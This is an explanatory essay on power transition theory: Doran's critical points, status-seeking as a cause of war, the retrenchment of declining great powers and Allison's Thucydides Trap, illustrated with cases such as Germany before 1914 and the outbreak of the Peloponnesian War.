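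In 1989, Doran also compared critical points with overtaking. He found that critical points were associated with major war whether or not one state was overtaking another, but overtaking was associated with major war only when a critical point was also present. Houweling and Siccama disputed these conclusions. If Doran is right, a change in a state's own trend is a better warning of war than its rank relative to a rival.

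Critical points can be so common that some wars will follow them by chance. Doran counts nine among the major powers in the 20 years after 1885. A war at almost any time in that period would probably have come within a few years of one. His accounts of wars before 1815 are even weaker evidence, because he had to estimate power shares without comparable data. For example, he describes Spain as peaking around 1580 and sending the Armada against England eight years later.

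### Had Germany peaked by 1914?

Doran places Germany's upper turning point about ten years before the First World War. This would explain why Germany can look like both a rising and a declining state in 1914. It had been gaining on Britain for decades, and its output was still growing by record amounts, but its share of power in the system had begun to fall.

The historian Paul Kennedy disagreed, because he thought Germany was still rising and that Europeans had greatly overrated Russia, whose economy was tiny by comparison. Doran replies that the size of the Russian economy is the wrong measure. He finds that Germany's share of European steel production peaked in the decade before the war, although Germany produced far more than any other European state. Germany was still gaining slowly relative to Britain, but its position relative to France and Russia had levelled off and begun to worsen.

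He also claims that Russia's small gains were enough to end Germany's rise. A small economy can stop a larger one's share from rising on its own only if it grows extremely fast. If Germany grew by 3 percent a year and another country of the same size grew by 2 percent, a third country with a tenth of Germany's output would have to grow by 13 percent a year to stop Germany's share from rising. If Germany did peak, more likely several countries were catching up at once.

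The timing is also a problem for the theory. If German leaders learned around 1904 that their country had peaked, we might expect them to have fought Russia in 1905, when they had the chance, instead of waiting nine more years. The elder Moltke had already called for preventive action in 1887, when Germany was still rising on Doran's curve. Germany's fear of Russia therefore does not seem to have depended on suddenly discovering a change in its own share of power.

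### Who attacks whom?

Doran goes further than Gilpin and proposes a rule for who attacks whom. The attacker has recently passed a critical point, and its target is a state that has been taking some of its share of power. He applies this rule to Germany and Russia in 1914, Iraq and Kuwait in 1990, and Prussia and France in 1870.

The German case fits Doran's rule only partly. Germany declared war on Russia first but sent most of its army through Belgium to attack France. France also meets Doran's condition, since Germany had begun to lose ground to it. But a rule that allows either target is less precise than he suggests.

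In the Prussian case, Doran finds an inflection point around 1865, five years before the war. Prussia was still gaining on France, but more slowly. The same slowdown appears when he compares Prussia with Britain and with Russia, so it does not explain why Prussia fought France. Doran counts Prussia as the attacker, though he accepts that it manipulated France into striking first.

### Can leaders recognise a critical point?

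A critical point can shock a government only if its leaders notice it. In the example, B's leaders in year 40 would expect a 44.4 percent share ten years later and actually have 44.0 percent. Measures of national power differ from one another by far more than this 0.4-point gap. The political scientist Charles Kupchan argues that leaders can tell whether their state is rising or declining but cannot identify a turning point, and that they respond instead to short-term changes in the balance of power.

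Doran answers that leaders follow long-term momentum and are seldom misled by brief fluctuations. He found only one false critical point in his data, for Russia in 1821. He asks why German leaders, if they knew their country had been rising, would have failed to notice when it stopped. He accepts that the change in power at an inflection point is almost invisible, but says it reverses the trend in what leaders expect, and that good intelligence will soon reveal this. He thinks leaders can sense such a change even if researchers struggle to date it with statistics.

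This reply is more convincing for turning points than for inflection points. A government can see after several years that its share has stopped growing, but a slight slowdown in growth is much harder to see. Even with hindsight, the 1980 study identified a second inflection point for the United States that does not appear in Doran's revised figures.

The best evidence would be records of leaders discussing such a change when it happened, and Doran offers few. The historians he quotes on Germany describe the country's earlier confidence that its success would continue, not its discovery that the success had ended. He also cites Henry Kissinger's remark in 1963 that the age of the superpowers was drawing to a close, as an example of a leader recognising the change. But Kissinger was then a Harvard professor, and he made the remark before American power peaked, which Doran himself dates to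 between about 1965 and 1970.

The same uncertainty affects Doran's advice for preventing war. He wants declining states to transfer some of their influence to rising ones before either reaches a critical point, while refusing illegitimate demands such as Hitler's. But he also argues that no one can predict when a critical point will come. A government that followed his advice would have to start making concessions while its position still looked secure, which is when Gilpin thinks it has the least incentive to make them.

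## Do rising powers fight for recognition?

As Doran observed, other governments may refuse to make room for a rising state. Some scholars of status think this refusal can itself lead to war, even when the rising state loses no territory or trade. Tudor Onea's *Between dominance and decline* (2013) defines status as an actor's rank in a social group. For Onea, a state's rank depends on its overall performance in economic strength, military strength and prestige, and prestige comes from success in war and diplomacy.

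Status differs from reputation, a term Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) use for any belief about an actor's traits or behaviour. A government can have a reputation for keeping its promises without anyone ranking it above other governments.

### Why states cannot simply seize or share a rank

A state's rank depends on what other governments believe and how they behave towards it, whereas it can conquer a province without their approval. In a review of the political scientist Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*), the reviewer Barry O'Neill points out that it makes no sense to claim high status in a group if nobody in the group realizes it.

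Two states can split a province, or the $100 in Fearon's example, but they cannot both rank first. For this reason, Onea thinks rivalries over rank tend to last longer than rivalries over territory. Membership in a group is easier to share than first place. After Italy unified, the great powers could treat it as a member of their group without expelling anyone, though each new member made the group less exclusive.

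### From refusal to force

As a state grows stronger, its leaders expect other governments to treat it as they treat the existing great powers. They may want a say in distant crises, invitations to important conferences, or acceptance of their right to colonies and a large fleet. If the established powers refuse, the rising state can put up with a lower rank, reject the international order altogether, or try to compel respect by arming, provoking confrontations or going to war.

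Renshon argues that governments seldom revise their beliefs about rank, so a state that wants to move up needs a public and dramatic event to change their minds. War is such an event, and Renshon thinks dissatisfied states fight because it often makes strategic sense. Richard Ned Lebow gives emotion a larger role in *The Past and Future of War* (2010). He argues that leaders angered by slights dismiss risks that would deter a calmer government.

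A rising state could still wait for recognition, since further growth should make it harder to ignore. But its leaders have a reason not to wait if they think the established powers will keep refusing recognition however strong their country becomes.

### When do states fight over rank?

The political scientist William Wohlforth expects states to compete most for status when the hierarchy among them is unclear. If one great power has the best army, another the largest navy and a third the most productive economy, each can claim first place on the measure that suits it. If one state leads on every measure, the others have little to dispute. But Beaumont (2020), in *Statuskonkurransens Grammatikk*, notes that people seldom agree on where states rank, even within a single area of policy. If hierarchies are nearly always unclear, that lack of clarity cannot explain why only some rivalries end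 in war.

Michelle Murray puts more of the responsibility on the established powers. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review essay, describes her argument that their failure to recognize rising powers' claims is the main cause of spirals of conflict during power transitions. Steven Ward, whose work the essay also reviews, thinks status best explains why rising powers try to overturn the international order. In his account, domestic moderates promise that the country will win acceptance if it follows the rules, but repeated refusals discredit them and strengthen hardliners who want to break with the order.

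Japan shows how this could happen. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Britain and the United States blocked a Japanese proposal to write racial equality into the League of Nations covenant. In 1924 the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants. These refusals embarrassed Japanese politicians who favoured cooperation with the West, and Japan left the League in 1933. But its army also had strategic and economic reasons for expanding in Manchuria, so wounded pride was at most part of the cause.

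Established powers may refuse recognition for reasons that have little to do with their own rank. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* examines why the United States denied Japan's claims to equality. It suggests that a government may refuse because the rights a newcomer claims conflict with its other interests, or because it fears that accepting the claim would discredit ideas that support order at home. Accepting Japan as an equal would have made it harder for the American government to defend laws excluding Asian immigrants.

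Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko describe ways to seek status without fighting. A state can imitate the leading powers in the hope of joining them, as Japan did when it adopted Western legal and political institutions in the late nineteenth century. It can also compete with them directly or try to excel at something else. They interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy in the late 1980s as an attempt to make the Soviet Union great by a shorter route than economic growth. The Soviet Union was in decline at the time, so declining states can use this strategy too.

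### Germany's navy

Germany had a strong army and industry but only a modest fleet in the late 1890s. In 1898 and 1900 its parliament passed laws, promoted by Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, to build a battle fleet that would eventually threaten Britain in the North Sea. Britain built more ships in response and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia.

Renshon thinks German leaders wanted the fleet to pressure Britain into conceding a status it would not give up willingly. He interprets Germany's conduct in Morocco similarly, where it threatened war in 1905 and sent a gunboat in 1911 although it had little interest in acquiring the country. Joslyn Barnhart, another reviewer in Levy and colleagues, concludes from Renshon's evidence that Germany was trying to influence Britain and France almost exclusively. German leaders wanted those two countries to treat Germany as a world power,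 and having a say in African affairs was a mark of that rank.

The rival explanation is that Germany built its fleet for security. Germany imported food and raw materials by sea, and the British navy could cut them off. British warships stopped German mail steamers during the Boer War, which helped Tirpitz win support for the second navy law. He argued that Britain would avoid war with a country whose fleet could do it serious damage, even if Britain would win. When the British minister Richard Haldane came to Berlin in 1912 to discuss limits on the fleet, the German government wanted a promise of British neutrality in return. That promise would have done far more to help Germany in a war against France and Russia than to raise its status.

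The fleet turned out to be a poor way to make Germany safer. It could not protect merchant ships in distant oceans, and it pushed Britain towards Germany's enemies. But Germany may still have built it for security, and Tirpitz may have misjudged how Britain would respond.

Levy adds that Germany abandoned the naval race in 1911–12, moved resources back to the army and improved relations with Britain. He thinks one could therefore argue that Germany was unwilling to fight for status. Rivalry with Britain still contributed to the First World War, but the ambition behind the fleet does not explain why Germany supported an Austrian attack on Serbia in 1914.

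### Testing the effect of a status deficit

In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) tests whether states that receive less status than they expect are more likely to start conflicts. He estimates a state's status from diplomatic missions, ranking it higher if more governments send it diplomats, and higher still if those governments themselves rank highly. He uses the state's other assets, such as military or economic power, to estimate how much status it expects. Its status deficit is the gap between the status it expects and the status it receives.

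He also sorts states into communities of peers, since few governments compare themselves with every other government. A state that ranks third among ten peers in power but sixth in diplomatic recognition has a deficit of three places. The same state might rank fortieth in the world on both measures, so a global comparison would not reveal its grievance.

In this test, Renshon analyzes individual states rather than pairs of rivals. He finds that states with larger status deficits are significantly more likely to start wars and militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Deficits within a state's own community matter most. He also finds that starting or winning a conflict raises a state's status over the next five and ten years. Barnhart notes that starting and winning a conflict brings only moderately more status than starting one. She suggests this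 may be because dissatisfied states pick fights they can easily win.

These results are associations, so the deficit may not cause the conflict. For example, governments may withdraw their diplomats from a state they distrust, and the same distrust may later lead to war. A deficit also doesn't mean that a state is rising, since a state can have one for decades without growing in power. But if status lags behind power, as Gilpin argues prestige does, rising states will tend to have deficits and declining ones will not. In that case, Renshon's finding suggests that rising states are more likely to start conflicts.

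Dissatisfied states do not necessarily attack the dominant state. According to Barnhart, Renshon finds that they tend to choose targets that are weaker than themselves but rank higher in status. Japan's attack on China in 1894 fits this pattern. Greve and Levy argue that Japan fought China, the traditional leader of East Asia, mainly to win recognition from the European powers. Robert Trager, also writing in Levy and colleagues, asks whether Renshon's finding partly reflects how a status deficit is defined. A state with a deficit is by definition strong for its rank, so the states ranked just above it will often be weaker.

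### Lebow's wars since 1648

Lebow's data set covers wars between states since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people and involved at least one rising, great or dominant power. He finds 94 such wars and uses historical studies to judge who started each one and why. Some wars had more than one motive, so he records 107 motives. Standing, his word for rank among states, accounts for 62 (58 percent), security for 19 (18 percent), revenge for 11 (10 percent) and material interest for 8 (7 percent). The other 7 fit none of these categories. Onea reports the 58 percent as a share of wars, but 62 of 94 wars would be 66 percent.

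Lebow concludes that rising and dominant powers are the most aggressive states. There are usually more great powers than rising or dominant ones, so he adds up the years that states spent in each category. We can use these totals to work out how often each type started a war.

| Type of state | Wars started | Total years in the category | Wars started per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 24 | 247 | 9.7 |
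| Rising | 29 | 643 | 4.5 |
| Great | 49 | 1,259 | 3.9 |
| Declining | At most 18 | 498 | At most 3.6 |

The figure for declining powers is a maximum because weak states started some of those 18 wars. Dominant powers have by far the highest rate, but it comes from only two countries, France before 1815 and the United States since the First World War. The rate for rising powers is less certain because elsewhere in the article Lebow counts only 16 wars started by rising powers, which would make their rate 2.5 per 100 years, well below the rate for great powers.

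Of those 16 wars, rising powers began six against weak states, three against declining ones and six against great powers, often with a powerful ally. Lebow argues that a rising power wants to be accepted as a great power and has to prove itself in war, but attacking a leading power would turn the others against it. Defeating a faded great power is safer and still impressive, as when the United States beat Spain in 1898. Lebow finds only two wars in which rising and dominant powers fought each other: the Franco-Spanish war that England joined in the seventeenth century, and the fighting between China and the United States in Korea.

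The strength of this evidence against power transition theory depends on how Lebow classifies states, and his categories don't let us decide between Organski and Copeland. He stops counting a state as rising once others recognize it as a great power, which happened in 1871 for Germany and 1905 for Japan. Germany's part in the two world wars and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor therefore don't count as attacks by rising powers. His declining powers are states that had already fallen far behind, such as eighteenth-century Spain and the later Ottoman Empire. He classes strong states that fear decline, the attackers in Copeland's theory, as great or dominant powers.

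### Separating standing from security

Lebow has to infer motives from documents and from what states did. He acknowledges that scholars tend to find the motives their own theories lead them to expect, and says he favoured motives other than standing wherever he could. Many cases remain debatable. He records both standing and security as motives for the First World War, although he thinks standing mattered more. He counts Japan's attack in 1941 as a war for security, though he too blames the oil embargo on Japan's own expansion. He adds that security would be more prominent if he had studied the motives of the states that were attacked.

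Leaders' own words do not settle whether status motivated them. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to take "second place among the Powers". Renshon thinks Russian leaders were mostly concerned about status. Levy and William Mulligan think these leaders feared that Russia would lose influence in the Balkans and look irresolute, and that the balance of power would turn against it. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov wrote little about honour and stressed the danger of Austrian domination of the Balkans.

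The disagreement matters because Russia was growing stronger and had good reason to delay a war. If its leaders were defending their country's rank, status explains why a rising state would not wait. But if they expected to lose power in the Balkans permanently, the bargaining model can explain their decision without considering status.

In *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War*, Gill-Tiney (2023) offers another material explanation, arguing that rising powers come into conflict with other major powers when they try to shut those powers out of weaker countries. In 1901 the Japanese statesman Itō Hirobumi tried to persuade Russia to accept Japanese control of Korea in exchange for Russian control of Manchuria. The two governments could not agree, and they were at war by 1904. Victory brought Japan recognition as a great power, but the negotiations had been about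 who would control Korea. Gill-Tiney examines the disputes of rising powers from 1816 to 2010 and reports more consistent support for his theory than for explanations based on status, relative power or domestic politics.

### Fighting to keep a rank

Concern for status can also lead a dominant or declining state into conflict. Onea agrees that a rising power does better to wait than to challenge the dominant state, and adds that it has little left to resent once it has overtaken its rival. But the dominant state fears demotion and tries to hold the rising power back. Onea expects this fear, which he calls status anxiety, to cause long rivalries. These may turn into war when the rising power, using force first, attacks a weaker country and the dominant state intervenes, turning a local conflict into a larger one.

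Choi's study of nearly 200 years of militarized disputes, in the *Journal of Peace Research*, finds that states losing status are also significantly more likely to start disputes. She measures status by how well connected a state is to several overlapping diplomatic communities. Losing status is not the same as losing power, but Lebow describes declining powers that attacked stronger states to avenge earlier defeats and almost always lost. The Ottoman Empire, for example, attacked Russia for this reason in the nineteenth century.

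Status anxiety does not always lead to a lasting rivalry. Onea finds that Britain's status anxiety towards the United States led to disputes, but the two countries did not become the long-term rivals his theory would predict.

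## What do declining powers usually do instead of fighting?

The American political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent tallied how declining great powers responded and found that most retrenched, cutting commitments, spending or risks abroad. Gilpin had claimed that leaders generally prefer war to decline, but he relied on examples rather than a count.

### Counting declines since 1870

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) compares 18 cases of "acute relative decline," in which a great power falls at least one place in the ranking by share of world GDP and stays down for at least five years. MacDonald and Parent give their main results in the Belfer Center policy brief *Resurrecting Retrenchment*.

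| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The declining power retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 | 61–83% |
| War broke out close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 of 18 | 6–22% |
| A retrenching power regained its former rank | 6 of 15 | 40% |

No state that failed to retrench regained its rank, but if 15 of the 18 states retrenched, there were only three such states. Even if each of the three had the same 40 percent chance of recovery as the states that retrenched, there would be about a one in five chance that none recovered. Sound finances and safe borders may also make it easier for a state both to retrench and to recover, so these figures are weak evidence that retrenchment causes recovery.

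MacDonald and Parent revised the list for their book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), which covers 16 cases. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) quotes their finding that 13 of the declining powers retrenched, two kept their existing policies, and one expanded. The book measures the depth of each decline by how much the state's share of all great powers' GDP fell in the five years after it lost its place. According to Ma (马, 2020), in a Chinese review of the book titled *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, a fall of less than 2 percentage points is shallow, 2 to 4 is moderate, and more than 4 is deep. MacDonald and Parent expect a state in shallow decline to economize mainly at home, and one in deep decline to reduce its commitments abroad as well.

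In the 2011 figures, great powers that were not declining enlarged their armed forces by an average of 2.1 percent over five years, while declining ones cut theirs by 0.8 percent. Great powers in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than average to start a dispute with another state. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to retrench.

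### Doubts about the count

MacDonald and Parent define retrenchment as "an intentional reduction in the overall cost of a state's foreign policy". *The false peril of great power retrenchment* (Graefrath, 2024) objects that such definitions group together very different policies, from trimming a budget to renouncing an alliance. They may also count ordinary restraint as retrenchment. The declining powers in the 2011 study still increased their military spending, by 2.2 percent over five years compared with 8.4 percent for the other powers. Some of them might have spent cautiously even if they had not been declining.

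The use of GDP raises a more serious problem. In an exchange with critics of their first article, published as Thompson, Haynes and colleagues (2012), *Decline and Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent defend GDP as an objective measure that works across countries and periods. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, replies that leaders act on their beliefs about decline, which GDP rankings often miss. The list has no cases for the United States or China, although tens of millions of Chinese people starved during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962. It also leaves out Germany's fear of decline in 1914, the central case for theorists of preventive war.

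That omission follows from the method, because a government that fights a preventive war acts before its rival overtakes it. If it wins, it may never lose its place in the ranking and so never enter the data. MacDonald and Parent's count is therefore good evidence of what governments do after a rival has passed them, but much weaker evidence of what they do when they expect to be passed.

Many of the cases also involve the same two countries. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) points out that Britain is the declining power in six of the 16 cases and Germany the rising power in eight. Britain may have been unusually good at declining peacefully. The reviewer also thinks losing first place differs from losing a lower rank, because the top state sets the rules. Germany, for example, may hardly care whether its economy ranks third or fifth.

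Ma notes that only three of the 16 cases come after the Second World War. Ma also notes that the declining state was highly belligerent in two of the 16, Britain from 1946 and the Soviet Union from 1987, though neither started a preventive war. The Soviet result is surprising, since Gorbachev was withdrawing his army from Afghanistan at the time. It suggests that dispute statistics can be a poor guide to the direction of a state's policy.

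### Matching commitments to means

The basic argument for retrenchment is that a state should not promise more than it can defend. Suppose a state has ten commitments abroad that each cost 10 units to defend properly, and its budget falls from 100 units to 80. Spending 8 units on each would leave all ten vulnerable, but if the state gives up the two least important, it can still defend the other eight properly.

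Ma lists four conditions that MacDonald and Parent expect to make retrenchment easier. One is a lower rank, because leaders of lower-ranked states tend to notice decline sooner, whereas leaders of the top state and its main rivals are more likely to hide it or delay their response. The others are having capable allies, being safe from invasion, and being able to leave one region without endangering the state's position in others.

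Capable allies are often hard to find. According to Graefrath, Kyle Haynes argues that a declining state will usually leave a region only if another state can take over its responsibilities and will preserve the order the declining state prefers. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) examines why the United States failed to hand over the defence of Western Europe early in the Cold War. The case bears on the argument by Christopher Layne and others that America's allies would balance against a powerful neighbour if they could no longer rely on American protection.

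Deep decline can leave a state with few good options. Ma describes two such cases, Russia from 1903 and France from 1925, in which the government retrenched less than MacDonald and Parent's theory predicts. Russia resisted thorough reform at home, and France could not build alliances strong enough to contain a recovering Germany.

### Britain leaves the Western Hemisphere

In the 1890s Britain still had colonies in the Americas and a treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. Over the next decade it gave way to the United States in three disputes. It accepted arbitration of British Guiana's border with Venezuela, let the Americans build and control a canal alone, and essentially accepted their position on the border between Alaska and Canada.

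*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) argues that Britain gave way to the United States because it needed its forces for more important disputes elsewhere. At its height, the Boer War kept 300,000 British troops in South Africa. The combined battle fleets of France and Russia, then allies, were almost as large as Britain's, and the two countries' ambitions clashed with Britain's from the Mediterranean to China. A war with the United States would have been hard to win and would have left the rest of the empire exposed. Still, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, favoured a tougher line over Venezuela, and the *Saturday Review* warned that surrender would only bring further demands.

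Britain lost fairly little by these concessions. In 1899 the arbitrators awarded British Guiana most of the territory it disputed with Venezuela, and Canada, not Britain, bore the loss in Alaska. None of the three disputes threatened India or the British Isles. By 1906 Britain had also closed its naval dockyards in Canada and withdrawn its last regular garrisons from there.

When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilized and France backed down. France had not concluded from the Venezuelan dispute that Britain would give way everywhere. However, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the late-Victorian policy of concentrating the fleet a mistake that the United States should avoid, because Britain gave up its ability to deter enemies around the world.

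### When conceding to one rival deters another

Fighting uses up a state's troops and money, which can make its next threat less believable. This weakens the usual objection to accommodation, that it encourages other challengers. Treisman accepts that a weak state with unlimited resources may benefit from fighting its first challenger, so that later ones think it is strong.

Suppose a declining state receives benefits worth 15 units from each of two rivals, which challenge it one after the other. A strong state can protect the full 15 units by fighting, but it loses 10 units in the fight. If it fights the first rival, it will be too weakened to recover more than 7.5 units from the second. It would still lose 10 units in a second fight, so the second rival knows that the state will give in. The state ends up with 5 units, which is the 15 it protected minus the 10 it lost by fighting.

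If it concedes to the first rival instead, it loses 15 units but keeps its forces intact. Even a strong state would make this concession, so it does not reveal weakness, and the second rival still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the state is strong. The second rival would lose 15 units by giving in. If it challenged the state, it would lose 25 against a strong one (the 15 units plus 10 from fighting) and nothing against a weak one, which would back down. Because a challenge would lose it 20 units on average, the second rival gives in. The declining state ends up with 15 units, three times what it would have had after fighting.

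Treisman contrasts Britain with Spain under Philip IV, whose ministers thought they had to defend Spain's reputation everywhere. Spain intervened in a disputed succession in the Italian duchy of Mantua while also fighting the Dutch. Its funding for the war in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch, who were not intimidated, captured a Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. Spain's efforts to raise more money for its wars provoked revolts in Catalonia and Portugal in 1640.

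These histories illustrate Treisman's argument but, as he says, do not test it. In his model, the first rival takes its prize and plays no further part. A rising state may instead use what it gains to make larger demands later, as the Finns feared Stalin would. Treisman accepts that a state should never give in to a rival that intends to destroy it at once. If the rival makes limited demands one at a time, conceding may at least help the state survive longer.

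### Buying time

Conceding can also give a state time to rearm. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* rejects the traditional view that Britain appeased Hitler in the naive hope of satisfying his grievances, and treats buying time as one possible purpose of appeasement. Delay helps the rival of a state in permanent decline, so buying time makes sense only if the state expects to do better later. British leaders expected this because they judged Germany's advantage to be temporary.

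Treisman reports that in 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, proposed spending less on imperial defence and more on an air force to deter Germany. He was even willing to stop defending the naval base at Singapore. The cabinet refused. In December 1937 the military chiefs warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain could defend itself against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Limited resources were one reason for appeasement. *When states appease* (2014) argues that Chamberlain also had strong electoral and party reasons to spend money at home.

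### Learning what a rising state wants

A declining state has less reason to attack a rising rival that will stay friendly, but the rival may be cooperating only because it is still too weak to do otherwise. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, argues that a declining state can learn more about the rival's intentions by withdrawing from a region. A hostile rival may then try to change the regional order because it faces less resistance. If the rival keeps cooperating, that is stronger evidence that it will stay friendly.

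For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rising state is hostile. While the government keeps forces in the region, the rising state behaves well whether it is friendly or hostile, so the government learns nothing about which it is. If the government withdraws, a hostile state has an 80 percent chance of trying to change the order, while a friendly one never does. If the government withdraws and nothing happens, the chance that the rising state is hostile falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent (the 10 percent chance that it is hostile and does nothing, divided by the 60 percent chance that nothing happens).

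Withdrawing from a region tests a rival's intentions only if the region is valuable enough to tempt a hostile state but not so valuable that losing it would badly hurt the declining state. A hostile rival may also wait until the declining state has withdrawn from more important places. If a hostile rival has only a 20 percent chance of acting early, peace after the withdrawal lowers the estimated probability that the rival is hostile from 50 percent to only about 44 percent.

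Alternatively, a declining state can pursue limited containment short of war. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that this gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, presumably because it will face some opposition however well it behaves. Both policies reduce the uncertainty that, in Copeland's theory, can lead a declining state to attack even a friendly rival.

### Will rivals take advantage?

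Joshua Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) examines how rising states treat declining ones. A rising state may support a declining state or prey on it by trying to weaken it further. In Shifrinson's theory, the choice depends on whether the declining state could help the rising state against another rival and whether it can still defend its own interests.

| | Declining state has strong forces | Declining state has weak forces |
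|---|---|---|
| **Useful against another rival** | Limited support | Extensive support |
| **Not useful** | Limited predation | Intense predation |

After 1945 Britain was weak but useful to the United States against the Soviet Union, and it received a large American loan in 1946. By 1990 the United States no longer needed Soviet help against anyone, and it pressed for a reunited Germany to join NATO as the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed. The theory implies that cutting forces too far is risky for a friendless state. The Federalist similarly concludes that a strong army and economy deter a rival better than expeditions or allies do.

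Attacks on declining powers seem to be uncommon. Defense One reports that MacDonald and Parent found that rising states do not usually treat declining powers as inviting targets, and that declining powers tend to win the conflicts they start. This may be partly because they choose their fights carefully.

Graefrath argues that withdrawing troops creates an opening for rivals only if the state also loses its authority over the area. The Soviet Union removed its troops from Romania by the summer of 1958 but continued to control the country through its government. He distinguishes four kinds of withdrawal:

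| | Partial withdrawal | Complete withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| **Military only** | Cutting back | Delegating |
| **Military, economic and diplomatic** | Downsizing | Abandoning |

He thinks abandoning an area is the only kind of withdrawal that regularly lets rivals gain much. He chose his three cases to show that the argument is plausible, so they do not establish how often withdrawals go wrong.

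Even successful retrenchment may alarm other states and help give them a motive for preventive war, as Russia's did for Germany before 1914. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia reduced its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. Zelikow argues that this recovery made Russian ministers more assertive in 1914 and increased German fears.

### Why leaders miss the chance to act early

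A preventive war is easiest to win when the challenger is still weak, but a dominant state often does little at that stage. Duan (2025) gives three explanations in *Power transition in process*. First, it is hard to tell which state will become a serious challenger, especially when a rising state accommodates the dominant one to avoid hostility. Second, a dominant state that is confident in its position may neglect the incentives and legitimacy that would keep secondary states on its side. Finally, a third country may reduce hostility between the two. In the 1970s, for example, the United States improved relations with China because both opposed the Soviet Union.

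Peace early in a transition may therefore mean only that the declining power's leaders have not yet recognized a threat. By the time they do, the challenger may be too strong to attack without unacceptable losses, which gives those leaders another reason to retrench.

### The chance of attack and the identity of the attacker

MacDonald and Parent's results are compatible with Copeland's, because declining states could make up most attackers even if few of them attack. Decline can greatly raise the risk of war and still usually end peacefully. Suppose 18 periods of decline produce one major war, and 100 similar periods without decline also produce one. Decline then makes a major war more than five times as likely, and half of the attackers are declining states, even though 17 of the 18 declines pass without a major war.

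Testing whether decline increases the risk of war requires comparing declining powers with others. MacDonald and Parent make this comparison for disputes and find that declining powers start fewer. But most disputes are minor, and a government saving its strength may avoid small quarrels but still be willing to fight the rival it fears most. Their figure for wars near a change in rank does not show whether declining powers are more likely to start wars, because the declining power may not have started them.

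Sixteen or eighteen cases are also too few to rule out a substantial danger. If every decline carried a 10 percent chance of preventive war, there would still be a nearly one in five chance that a set of 16 declines would include no such war.

Even a small chance of war matters when the war could be as destructive as the First World War. If one decline in 20 led to a war that did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary retrenchment, that war would account for more than four-fifths of the expected harm from decline. A rising state should expect a declining rival to retrench, but it still has good reason to avoid convincing the rival's leaders that war is their last chance.

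## Is there a Thucydides Trap?

MacDonald and Parent found a war around the time of a change in rank in at most 4 of their 18 cases. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, using a different list, found that 12 of 16 contests between rising and ruling powers (his term for dominant states) since about 1500 ended in war. He calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), he writes that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power, "the resulting structural stress makes ...".

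Allison uses "structural stress" to mean that the rising power expects more influence and respect while the ruling power fears losing its place. Each side becomes more suspicious of the other, so a crisis they might otherwise have settled can lead to war. He does not think war is inevitable, and he studies the four peaceful cases for ways to avoid it.

The Thucydides Trap is the claim that power transitions raise the danger of war, but it does not specify which side would attack. The ruling power may attack out of fear, the rising power may attack out of ambition, or an ally may draw both into its own quarrel.

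### What Thucydides wrote

Thucydides thought the truest cause of the Peloponnesian War was the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In the best-known English translation, these "made war inevitable". The Greek verb, *anankasai*, means "to compel". A more literal translation is that the Athenians, by growing great and frightening the Spartans, compelled them to fight. People often say they were compelled to do something they could have refused, so the verb may describe strong pressure rather than certainty.

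James Lee argues in IGCC's *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum* (2026) that translators inadvertently exaggerated the link between Thucydides and power transition theory. He points out that Thucydides also gave great weight to leaders such as Themistocles and Pericles, who could have chosen differently. Chan finds anger, envy and arrogance in the *History* as well as fear. Levy considers this reading plausible and cites the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, who thinks Thucydides was warning above all about the overconfidence of great powers.

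The historian Arthur Waldron's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017) says the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian proved long ago that the Greek text contains no such trap. McKinney's *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap* (2017) accepts that Allison's interpretation has problems but finds Waldron's review superficial. The Scholar's Stage's *Everybody Wants a Thucydides Trap* notes that Thucydides was explaining one war and did not state a law about others.

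### How the Peloponnesian War began

In 433 BC Athens made a defensive alliance with Corcyra (now Corfu), which was at war with Sparta's ally Corinth. Athenian ships soon fought Corinthian ones. Athens then besieged Potidaea, a Corinthian colony that had revolted from the Athenian empire. It also passed the Megarian decree, which closed the empire's ports to traders from Megara, another Spartan ally.

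Sparta's allies complained, and in 432 the Spartan assembly debated what to do. King Archidamus advised his people to keep negotiating while they spent two or three years preparing. The magistrate Sthenelaidas told them to vote for war and not let Athens grow any stronger. A large majority voted that Athens had broken the peace treaty of 446. Spartan envoys later said there would be no war if Athens repealed the Megarian decree, but Pericles persuaded the Athenians to refuse and offer arbitration, as the treaty provided.

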